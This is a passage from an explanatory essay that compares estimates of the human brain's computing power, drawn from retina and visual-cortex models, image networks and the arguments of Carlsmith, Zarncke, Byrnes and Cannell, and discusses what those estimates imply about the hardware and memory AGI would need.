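Moravec's estimate of 10^9 leaves out several things the retina does. It can compensate for the delay in its signals by anticipating where a moving object will be. When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells respond to the missing flash. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day.

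Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), has three layers and predicts how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes, using a patch of 50 by 50 pixels as input. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The cells' own reliability was about 0.8, so the network was close to the best result one could expect.

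Predicting one cell's output for one second takes this network about 2 × 10^10 FLOP. Nearly all of that goes into layers that many cells could share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only slightly more, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million ganglion cells in a human retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s. But an actual experiment covers only 5 to 15 cells. If ten cells shared each network, the retina would take 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who did these calculations, acknowledges having no clear way to decide how many cells should share a network.

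Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate retinal cells with a different kind of network, which accounted for about 80% of the explainable variation in the cells' responses. The network uses about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83 ms of activity, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that each cell needs its own network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina.

Both figures are at least 10,000 times higher than Moravec's, largely because they are estimates for a different task. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to find edges and movements in a picture. The networks have to reproduce the spikes of particular cells, including any details that a robot would not need. An artificial retina for a blind person does need those details, because the rest of the brain has adapted to them. The neuroscientist Markus Meister, co-author of the estimate of ten bits per second, discusses such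 implants in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), one of the interviews behind Carlsmith's survey. After thirty years of work, people with the implants were still functionally blind. Meister blames the electrodes, each of which stimulates many nerve fibres at once, and says that people in the field generally think they could compute the right spikes.

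Even for imitating spikes, 10^13 may be too high. Meister says that fairly simple models, which treat each neuron as a single point, explain about 80% of the variation in the retina's responses to natural scenes. Suppose a program ran Izhikevich's two-equation model for each of the retina's 100 million neurons:

10^8 neurons × 13 FLOP per ms × 1,000 ms per second ≈ 10^12 FLOP/s

This is ten to a hundred times less than the two networks need. Meister thinks fewer models than neurons would be enough, because the retina repeats the same circuits many times. Scaling up the result by the number of neurons gives about 10^15 for the brain, the same as the mechanistic estimate with this model, because both calculations now assume the same amount of computation per neuron.

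EfficientNet-B2, the small network that names objects, gives another reason to suspect that the retina networks waste computation. At ten pictures a second it uses 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. Yet it takes in 150,000 numbers per picture, compared with the salamander network's 2,500 pixels, and its early layers have to find edges before the later ones can name objects. Carlsmith also points out that the researchers did not try to make the retina networks small. But researchers have tested these networks only on small black-and-white patches and a narrow range of scenes, and a complete imitation of the retina might need more computation. He treats the totals of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17.

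### How well image networks match the visual cortex

The retina is small and specialised, so several people have started from the visual cortex instead. They match it with networks that recognise objects, partly because these networks can predict what its neurons will do.

A typical test works like this. Researchers show a monkey some pictures and record its neurons, then run the same pictures through a network that has learned to name objects. For each neuron, they look for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that matches the neuron's responses to most of the pictures, and check whether the same sum predicts its responses to the rest. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that this accounted for about half of the explainable variation in V4 and inferior temporal cortex, although the network had learned nothing from brains. (The explainable variation is the part that recurs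 when the animal sees the same picture again.)

The result was similar for V1. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) write in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that earlier models had predicted V1's responses to natural pictures "quite poorly". They predicted 51.6% of the explainable variation with a network trained to name objects, and 49.8% with one trained directly on the neurons' responses.

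The newest results are better for monkeys and mixed for people. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight collections of brain recordings. For a large set of macaque recordings from V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, the noise-corrected correlation between predicted and actual responses reached 0.80, or 0.85 with a more flexible way of combining the network's values. Squaring these correlations shows that the networks predicted roughly 64% to 72% of the explainable variation. For human brain scans, the best correlations were 0.72 in one collection and 0.49 in another. For signals recorded outside the head, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.45.

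A functional estimate needs the computing power of the network that does the region's job, which is harder to determine because the match with the brain doesn't improve steadily with network size. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that larger networks trained on more pictures kept getting closer to primates in which objects they confused, but their match with neural responses levelled off. In the 2026 study, the match levelled off for every kind of recording covered, and networks of very different sizes ended up with similar scores. Further training on brain recordings improved the match a little but made the networks slightly worse at naming objects.

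In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, compressed versions of a network predicted human brain scans better than the full version did in parts of V1, V2, V3 and V4. So we cannot use how closely a network resembles the cortex to decide whether to put 10^9 or 10^12 FLOP per picture into the formula.

A good match is also weaker evidence of a shared method than it may seem. Konrad Kording, who helped test the methods of neuroscience on a simulated chip, makes this point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*. He says that simple models explain about 30% of the variation in V1 activity, but that you could explain half of the variation in the activity of a computer's transistors just by knowing that the computer is switched off at night.

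### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith makes a loose estimate despite these problems. He starts with the 10^10 FLOP/s that EfficientNet-B2 needs to process ten images a second, about the fastest rate at which people can recognise them. He then has to guess how much more computation a network would need to classify images as well as a person in all conditions, and how much of the visual cortex does this kind of work.

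| | Extra computation to reach human level | Part of the cortex that does the job | Share of the brain's neurons | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 times | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 times | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The factor of 10 allows for the larger number of signals the eye sends. The factor of 100 is roughly the extra computing power needed for BiT-L, which handles unfamiliar pictures better. Carlsmith says the factor of 1,000 is arbitrary. The neuron counts are also uncertain. A 1995 estimate puts human V1 at about 300 million neurons, but newer counts in chimpanzees suggest the true number could be up to ten times higher.

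Carlsmith uses the result to check his mechanistic range. An estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s would require EfficientNet-B2 to have less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He finds that hard to believe, so he takes the result as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. But starting from EfficientDet-D7, which detects multiple objects in an image, would raise all the figures 300-fold.

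### Zarncke's estimate

Zarncke's *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes a simpler comparison. Zarncke matches the whole of V1 with CoAtNet-7, the large network that uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP to name the main object in a picture. He takes V1 to have 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, about 0.3%, and assumes ten pictures a second:

2.6 × 10^12 FLOP × 10 per second = 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for V1

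2.6 × 10^13 × (86 × 10^9 ÷ 280 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain

Zarncke chose V1 alone to be cautious, since a smaller region makes the estimate for the whole brain larger. After collecting most of the numbers, he realised that the network does not do what V1 does. It processes a still picture of about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. The visual system also has to combine blurred fragments as the eyes jump, build something like a three-dimensional model of the scene, and follow what moves and what people are doing. Some of this may happen outside V1. He knew of programs for several of these tasks, but none that came close to human performance. He concluded that his starting assumption did not hold and considered not publishing the estimate.

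The comparison is also wrong in the opposite direction, because V1 doesn't name objects. Naming objects is usually thought to require the whole ventral stream. Modeling V1 takes only a small part of an image network. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) took the first layer of one, adjusted it to fit recordings from macaques, and used it to predict how V1 neurons respond to new pictures. For 84% of the neurons, the predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the average response. That threshold is low, but the result suggests that CoAtNet-7 does a lot of computation that has no counterpart in V1.

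### Changing one factor at a time

The next table shows how changing one number, or two in one row, affects Zarncke's result. The network that needs less computation is EfficientNet-B2 at ten pictures a second. The larger region is the entire visual cortex, assumed earlier to make up 18% of the neocortex.

| Change | Machine, FLOP/s | Share | Result, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.3% of the brain's neurons | 8 × 10^15 |
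| Cheaper network | 10^10 | 0.3% of the brain's neurons | 3 × 10^12 |
| Larger region | 2.6 × 10^13 | 18% of the neocortex | 1.4 × 10^14 for the neocortex |
| Cheaper network and larger region | 10^10 | 18% of the neocortex | 6 × 10^10 for the neocortex |
| V1 has 3 billion neurons | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3.5% of the brain's neurons | 7 × 10^14 |
| Network does 1% of V1's job | 2.6 × 10^13 | 0.003% of the brain's neurons | 8 × 10^17 |

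The results range from 6 × 10^10 to 8 × 10^17, a factor of more than ten million, though none of the inputs is unreasonable. Both networks classify objects about as well as people do on the usual test, and each row is based on a defensible view about which part of the brain does the same job.

Some of the drop occurs because the two rows for the neocortex leave out the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, which has 80% of the neurons. Scaling Zarncke's figure for V1 up to the neocortex alone, which has about 16 billion neurons, gives 1.5 × 10^15. Using the whole visual cortex instead of V1 lowers the estimate about another tenfold.

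The lowest figure would mean that each neuron in the neocortex does the equivalent of only three or four operations a second. That might be possible if the brain were extremely inefficient. A simpler explanation is that the visual cortex as a whole does more than a network that can only label photographs.

### Whether the machine does the region's whole job

Kording at first sounds optimistic about this assumption. He told Carlsmith that about half of the brain's hardware handles vision and that machines can already do much of what vision involves, such as detecting objects and dividing up a scene, with very modest computing power. Chess and multiplying large numbers also turned out to be easy with the right hardware, though people once thought they required great intelligence. If the other half of the brain does nothing much harder than vision, 2019 hardware might have been enough to match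 a person.

But in the same conversation he doubts that anyone can say what the whole job of vision is. People look at a water bottle to find out what it is, but also whether and where they can grasp it. The rest of the brain may need answers to a vast number of such questions, and Kording thinks the only way to discover what they involve is to build a system that learns to answer them all.

Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming objects is a tiny part of seeing, and she would also expect a complete system to need more computing power than an image classifier. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), she guesses that the brain recognises objects only after it has built a description of the person's surroundings, including what things are made of and what one can do with them. She also warns against exaggerating how much people see, because we do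 not see sharply or in colour at the edges of our view, even though we have the impression that we do.

There may not be a definite share to put into the formula. Kording says neuroscientists are abandoning the view that each area of the cortex has one simple job, such as detecting edges in V1. When researchers look for a signal that matters to an animal, they tend to find it everywhere. In the main movement area, for example, rewards explain more of the activity than movement does. Meister likewise expects that attempts to give each piece of the brain its own function will fail, because the pieces are so closely connected.

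Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. If that question has no right answer, saying "at least a millionth" is no safer than giving a large number. This objection is weaker for the retina, because nearly all of its signals travel in one direction and its output leaves through a single nerve.

### Whether other regions cost as much

Scaling up also requires the rest of the brain to resemble the part whose computing power has been estimated. Moravec states this assumption explicitly on Edge, writing that most of the brain remains mysterious but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

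Scaling up by the number of neurons, as Zarncke does, can cause large errors. The cerebellum accounts for about four-fifths of his total but uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. He lists V1's power as 0.18 watts, or 0.9% of the brain's 20 watts, so scaling by energy would give 3 × 10^15, a little over a third of his result.

Neurons also differ within the cortex. In chimpanzees, they are packed up to 3.5 times as densely in V1 as in some other areas. A typical neuron outside V1 has more room for synapses and might do more computation. If so, counting neurons would underestimate the computing power needed to match those areas.

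Sandberg's other objection to Moravec was that the retina is highly optimised and has a regular structure, so it could be a misleading sample. Moravec replied that because vision is so important to survival, evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case scaling up from it would overestimate the brain's computing power. Meister also considers the retina complex, since it has perhaps a hundred types of cell and uses almost all the known neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. He would accept scaling up from it to set an upper limit, though he had not done the calculation himself.

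Meister knows of cortical neurons that can't be modeled as a single point. In the main excitatory cells of the cortex, the branches farthest from the cell body behave differently from it. Two connected points capture the difference fairly well, which only doubles the computation. Kording suspects that a realistic model would have to divide each neuron into hundreds or even thousands of compartments, so his estimate of the computing power needed for the same piece of cortex would be much higher than Meister's.

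Learning seems more likely to matter than any other difference between the retina and the rest of the brain. The retina adapts to changes in light, but researchers have looked there for more sophisticated learning, such as storing images, and have not found it. The cortex learns all the time, while the weights of an image network in use stay fixed, so none of these estimates includes the computation needed for learning. Kording thinks that learning takes the brain about as much computation as processing does, which would double the totals. But he says it could take most of the computation if the brain has to update itself every few milliseconds. He adds that an artificial system might not need to update so often.

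## What brain figures say about the hardware AGI needs

An estimate of the brain's computing power can show that a given amount is enough for AGI, but not that it is the minimum. To show that AGI needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, someone would have to rule out every program that needs less, including those nobody has thought of. The true minimum could be slightly below the brain estimate or a million times below it.

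As much computation as a brain uses would be enough for AGI only with the right software. Without it, the first AGI might be so inefficient that it uses more computation than a brain. Brain figures therefore put an upper limit only on what a good program would need.

In a post for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith notes that classic analyses by Moravec and Kurzweil emphasised the date when computers would become "equivalent" to the brain. Forecasts based on that date are weaker because AGI could arrive before it if someone finds a method that needs less computing power, or long after it if the software takes longer to find.

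How far the minimum lies below the brain figure depends partly on how efficient evolution made the brain. Byrnes has limited sympathy for the view that AGI will become far more efficient than the brain because evolution barely selected for skill at writing code or inventing technology. He mostly rejects the opposite view, that AGI will stay much less efficient for a long time because programmers will struggle to reproduce the finely tuned machinery that evolution built into the brain. He guesses that leaving out irrelevant functions such as smell would roughly halve the computing power needed. The change from neurons to silicon could matter more. For example, he thinks a computer would not need a cerebellum, because the whole structure is a workaround for slow nerve signals.

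### A 286, a home computer and an insect

The lowest estimates come from Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more better algorithms could get out of existing hardware, citing a 44-fold improvement over seven years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a person's, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. His remark about a home computer from 1995 was about what people could achieve without a superintelligence's help, and he thought they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close to that limit.

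Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, but relays the objection to the first that processing video in real time takes at least a few operations per pixel in each frame. At 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, that is about 9 million pixels a second. A 286 ran at roughly 10 million cycles a second and needed at least two cycles per instruction, so it couldn't do even one operation per pixel.

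The pixel objection rules out good eyesight on a 286, but general intelligence does not require it. Blind people do the full range of intellectual work, and a machine could also use a smaller picture. At 100 by 100 pixels five times a second, a 286 would have about 200 cycles per pixel, but spending them on vision would leave few for thinking.

Memory is a harder problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and even a superintelligence could not store more than that in it. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough. In 2023 he estimated that an adult's knowledge takes up to 10 gigabytes, about 600 times as much. A program can sometimes recompute information instead of storing it, but he thinks the 286 is probably too slow for that.

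A home computer from 1995 did roughly 10^8 operations a second, ten million times fewer than Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for the brain. It would have taken almost four seconds to process one face with FaceLiVTv2-S, the small network for phones. That network uses up to 80,000 times fewer operations than the visual cortex has synaptic events in a glance. Even if programmers could achieve the same reduction for the whole brain, Carlsmith's figure would fall only to about 10^10, still a hundred times too much for the 1995 machine. The evidence from vision therefore doesn't support an estimate nearly as low as Yudkowsky's, though it doesn't refute him, because a cleverer method might need fewer operations.

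Paul Christiano starts his case for a low figure with chess. Strong players feel that the game draws on all their intelligence, and AI researchers once expected it to be hard for machines. According to Christiano, a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" can play much better than a human. Byrnes finds this plausible. He guesses that a network like the one in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses.

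The bee does better if we compare operations instead of size. At one spike per second per synapse, its brain handles about 10^9 synaptic events a second. One pass through a 50-million-parameter network takes at least 10^8 FLOP, so evaluating ten chess positions a second already takes as many operations as the bee's whole brain. AlphaZero evaluates thousands of positions for each move.

Christiano's main point still holds, because even thousands of evaluations take far less computation than a human brain could do in the same time. He thinks people make better use of their brains in science than in chess, but that nobody knows by how much. He finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people "pretty badly" at those tasks. Moravec, by contrast, had taken the success of chess machines as support for his figure for the whole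 brain.

But chess suits machines unusually well. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can work out exactly what position any line of play leads to. A scientist has to discover the rules, often through slow and expensive experiments. Chess shows that a task can feel very demanding and still need little computing power. Whether this is also true of science remains an open question, and chess provides little evidence either way.

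### The case for one gaming PC

Byrnes takes a middle position. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run AGI at human speed. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. He sets a higher standard for AGI than the one used so far, a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He also allows about three years for people to make the program efficient once the method is widely known.

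Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second and lowers the top of the range to 10^14. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because the higher figure rests on an unexplained number from a talk and on a calculation that rounds up several times and assumes that every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on the cortex's main excitatory cells. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than one, because the fastest-firing neurons are small and have fewer synapses.

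With one FLOP per event, the upper limit is 10^14 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. His guess of a hundredfold saving from avoiding emulation overhead lowers the need further:

10^14 FLOP/s ÷ 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s

The card would then be about 80 times as fast as AGI needs. But if an event takes 100 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, that cancels the hundredfold saving and the margin disappears. Byrnes's case that the card can do arithmetic fast enough is therefore fairly strong unless his one FLOP per event and his hundredfold saving are both wrong.

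In December 2025 he added an example to support the saving. The article about emulating the Super Nintendo also mentions a program that simulates very old games transistor by transistor. In 2011 even the fastest PC available couldn't use it to run Pong, a game from 1972, in real time. The example makes it plausible that emulation overhead can be huge, but Pong's circuits are not neurons, so it doesn't show how large the overhead would be for the brain.

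Byrnes also lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that AI researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, and will compensate with much larger machines. The third on his list is that he has misunderstood how much memory AGI needs, the question on which he disagrees most sharply with Jacob Cannell.

### Memory and the movement of data

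A program has to store information and fetch it in time to use it. Computer chips do arithmetic in one place and keep most of their data in another. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which they can move data between the two. The brain has no such separation, because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that AGI needs so much hardware because of its memory requirements. He accepts that one graphics chip from 2021 can do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but the chip has less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. If a synapse stores about five bits, as he estimates, 10^14 synapses hold roughly 60 terabytes. Storing the network therefore takes about 1,000 chips, which can together run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

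The copies matter because of the way graphics chips reach their top speed. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that chips of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations a second on dense grids of numbers, but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. Suppose that each weight takes up one byte and that the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition:

10^12 weights per second × 2 operations = 2 × 10^12 operations per second

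That is 0.2% of the chip's top speed. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip must use each weight about 500 times per fetch. One way is to run hundreds of copies of the same mind in parallel, so that they share each fetch.

By Cannell's figures, then, running 1,000 identical AI workers takes about 1,000 chips, and running just one takes almost as many. Needing only about one chip per worker also depends on the copies staying identical. If each one learns different things, their weights will differ and each will need its own memory to store them.

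Moving the data also takes energy. Cannell calculates the cost of reading 10^15 bits across the 3 centimetres between a large chip and its memory:

10^15 bits × 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre × 3 × 10^7 nanometres = 3,000 joules

Moving the weights 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, while by his figures the brain runs on about 10 watts. The brain avoids most of this energy use by leaving the weights where they are. It sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and there are about 10,000 synapses for every neuron.

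Cannell concludes from calculations like this that the brain is close to the practical limits of physics for its size and speed. But a data centre doesn't have to match the brain's energy use. At 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, 300 kilowatts cost $60 an hour, about as much as a skilled professional. If 1,000 copies shared each reading of the weights, the cost would be 6 cents an hour per copy.

Byrnes disagrees mainly with the 60-terabyte figure. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information found in a large language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks this would compress to about 10^10 bits. Multiplying by ten for the whole cortex gives 10^11 bits, or about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount, and even that rate seems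 rather high to him.

This leaves only a thousandth of a bit for each synapse, so he has to explain why the brain has so many. In the visual cortex, the repeated edge detectors account for many of them. Elsewhere, he suggests, the brain may need many copies of one fact because its synapses calculate as well as store. A bit of knowledge used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A computer could store that bit once and use it 1,000 times, which would also reduce the bandwidth problem.

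The RTX 4090 can fetch 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times. Byrnes doubts that it would need to. People often need a friend to remind them that a painting resembles a silly drawing from school. They would always notice the resemblance themselves if they searched everything they knew whenever they looked at a painting. Most memories seem to stay inactive until another thought triggers them, and a program could likewise leave most of its knowledge untouched at any moment.

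Byrnes showed Cannell a draft and paraphrases two criticisms Cannell made. The first is that compressing human memory would save space but require more computation. Byrnes replies with a rough comparison in which the language model GPT-3 needed less computation per thought than the cortex, although it stored its knowledge far more compactly. The second is that people are too capable to know a hundred times less than a language model does. Byrnes replies that people's advantage lies in working out how to do something new, which doesn't depend much on stored facts. He still lowered his probabilities a little.

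In June 2024 Byrnes corrected his memory estimate. A reader had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly knew 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Well-compressed text of that length takes up about 3 gigabytes, and Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes is now comfortable only with an upper limit of about 100 gigabytes. He had assumed the card had 16 gigabytes of memory, so a mind that used the full 100 would not fit on it. The PC could keep dormant memories on its disk, but would take longer to fetch them.

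His other correction is a bigger problem for the argument. He had overlooked the difference between the useful information a system holds and the space it needs to learn. A learning system may have to keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. After training, engineers can discard this record and compress the rest into a much smaller network, which works for a system that has finished learning. But Byrnes wants an AGI that can make discoveries, and he says people's main advantage over AI is that they can figure out tasks they don't know how to do. Such a system might have to keep much of the record while it runs. Byrnes still stands by his original probabilities.

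Both men think one graphics chip can do roughly enough arithmetic for AGI. But their estimates of the memory needed differ by a factor of 6,000, or 600 after the correction, and even an accurate count of FLOP/s can't settle that disagreement.

### High figures as a barrier

Others have cited high estimates of the brain's computing power as a reason to expect AGI late or never. When Byrnes wrote his post, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much computing power a human-level AGI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median forecast was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

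Byrnes found only one forecaster there, Anthony Aguirre, with a specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre thought it would be surprising if evolution had not come within a factor of a hundred or so of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. At that efficiency, the brain's 20 watts could support an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replies that much of this energy goes into moving signals. A nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, and erases no information in the process. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times the basic thermal unit of energy, kT. That would be computing near the limit only if each spike did the work of millions of FLOP, which Byrnes does not believe.

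The forecasters may have had a different kind of system in mind. Their question required much less than von Neumann's abilities, and Byrnes suggests that a huge model built by today's methods might meet that standard by brute force. People can therefore forecast higher hardware needs for an easier goal if they expect to reach it sooner and with cruder programs.

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. One condition was that running such a system would cost less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent. They gave it a 16% chance, largely because they thought matching the brain would take a great deal of computing.

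If a brain figure is only an upper limit, it can't support such a low probability without further argument. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that a forecast for 2043 depends on the programs people will have by then, which may be far from the best possible. That is a fair answer, but it makes the hardware barrier depend on a forecast about software. Even if the cost condition were certain to hold, their total would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%, because the other nine conditions would still keep it low.

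Byrnes discusses a similar argument, that the first AGI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest computers. He thinks this is far from certain. People do many more experiments on small machines than on the largest ones, so a start-up or a university group might find a much better algorithm first, and would then have good reason to get it working on the hardware it already owned.

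### From seeing to reasoning

These estimates assume that the brain is equally efficient at every task. The evidence from fast recognition is about vision, which animals have depended on for hundreds of millions of years. People have done modern science for only a few centuries and written computer programs for less than a century, so evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to either.

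Cannell argued about this with a critic online in the early 2010s. He credited the brain with 10^15 synapses that could each switch 1,000 times a second, and his own computer with 10^9 transistors that switched 10^9 times a second. Both come to 10^18 switches a second, but the brain is slow and extremely wide while the computer is fast and narrow. Cannell thought this made the brain superb at vision, pattern recognition and inference, and the computer superb at long chains of exact calculation. (Most synapses in fact receive a spike about once a second or less, so the brain's total is at least a thousand times too high as a measure of what it actually does.)

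Cannell's critic replied that the brain was better at vision than anything else we knew of, but that this didn't make it good in any absolute sense. Cannell thought this was like doubting that Usain Bolt is good at running. The critic has since proved at least partly right, because some face-recognition programs match strangers' faces better than most people do, with a tiny fraction of the operations.

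The critic also doubted that vision mattered much. A machine that recognised faces much faster than people do would not be very impressive, because face recognition isn't what holds back the design of new algorithms or the search for a theory of everything. If so, the speed of human face recognition is little help in estimating what hardware an AI scientist needs.

Cannell answered that the cortex repeats much the same circuit everywhere, with no special one for vision, and that a region becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes. Cats raised without seeing vertical lines can't see them later. People can also learn a crude kind of sight from a device that turns a camera's picture into signals on the tongue. Mammals have had this circuit for much longer than people have had science, so he thought evolution might have brought it close to the best possible design. He agreed that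 the larger arrangement of the human brain is more recent and leaves more room for improvement. His critic wasn't convinced that the circuit was so uniform, and pointed to people who can see but never learn to recognise faces.

Even if Cannell is right about the circuit, only some of its efficiency carries over from one task to another. A synapse may use equally little energy per event whether it helps with a face or an equation, but the number of events the brain spends on a problem depends on its method, which can be very inefficient. A person who takes ten seconds to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers uses 10^14 to 10^16 synaptic events, while a computer needs one operation. Cannell would say that an AGI can use a calculator, and that the hard part is understanding what to calculate. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured how efficiently the brain does that part.

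Slow neurons are also a much bigger handicap in reasoning than in recognition. A glance leaves time for a few dozen neural steps at most, while a proof can take hours of thought in which each idea depends on the last. An electronic system might reach the same result with less total computation by using long chains of fast steps that a brain is too slow to complete.

Byrnes partly allows for this. Humans have evolved very little since the invention of science, so he assumes that the brain's design isn't the best one for doing science, and counts this as a further reduction, of uncertain size, in the computing power AGI needs. Christiano's crow is a stronger version of the same idea.

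The machines' success at recognition may not carry over to reasoning. Engineers trained FaceLiVTv2-S on 17 million labelled photographs and could check every answer. There is no similar collection of labelled scientific discoveries, and it can take years to find out whether a theory is right. The brain may be inefficient at recognising faces and still be hard to beat at forming new ideas. The recognition results give us a reason to doubt that brain figures are close to the minimum for every task, but we can't use them to calculate how much less computing power reasoning could need.

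### What current work does with the figures

Recent papers often treat an estimate of the brain's computing power as the amount needed to run one artificial mind or worker. They divide the available computing power by this estimate to calculate how many could run.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could change the economy. The model uses the amount of computing used to train and run AI to calculate what share of tasks AI can do and how much digital labour is available for each. For running AI, it starts from 10^15 FLOP/s and adds one to two orders of magnitude, which gives 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A fixed stock of chips would then support 10 to 100 times fewer digital workers than it would at 10^15 FLOP/s. The effect on the economy could be smaller, because in the model, investment responds to the returns from AI, and more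 investment means more chips.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses Carlsmith's 10^15 directly. He wants to know how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and flexible intelligence could exist by 2050, which is a different question from how many AGIs there could be. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can do about 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s by then. If digital minds get 0.1% of that:

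3.25 × 10^25 × 0.001 ÷ 10^15 = 3.25 × 10^7

The result is about 33 million minds running at once. Shiller also considers 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, because much of the brain controls the body or handles the senses, and people born with only one hemisphere of the cortex can live normally. At 10^14, the same chips would support 325 million minds.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support. He takes one brain to be equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, and calls this a rough yardstick, not a claim about minds. He assumes that AI hardware does 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the world's present energy supply, if all of it went to computing, would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion "brain-equivalents".

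The next table shows how both results change with the brain figure. The last column gives the power needed for one brain-equivalent at Sharma's level of efficiency.

| Brain figure, FLOP/s | Minds in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, with 0.1% of compute | Brain-equivalents from all of today's energy | Power for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 325 million | 200 billion | 100 watts |
| 10^15 | 33 million | 20 billion | 1 kilowatt |
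| 10^16 | 3.3 million | 2 billion | 10 kilowatts |
| 10^17 | 330,000 | 200 million | 100 kilowatts |

Sharma's choice of figure determines whether machine brains could outnumber people. With about 8 billion people in the world, there would be one machine brain for every four people at 10^16, and more than two for every person at 10^15. Sharma warns that the counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the comparison.

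Shiller's calculation has a larger source of uncertainty than the brain figure. He considers shares of computing power from 0.001% to 10%, a ten-thousandfold range. He also expects interest in digital minds to limit their number more than chip supply does.

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s estimates how much computing power would be enough to run a mind, and the evidence doesn't support treating it as the amount a mind needs. If the estimate is right, dividing a stock of chips' total computing power by it gives the minimum number of minds those chips could run with the right software. With better methods the same chips might run thousands of times more, and with wasteful ones they might run far fewer. Several papers use 10^15, but that adds little support for it. Shiller took the number from Carlsmith, so if Carlsmith's estimate is wrong, Shiller's count is wrong by the same factor.

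## How the compute used by current AI systems compares with the brain figures

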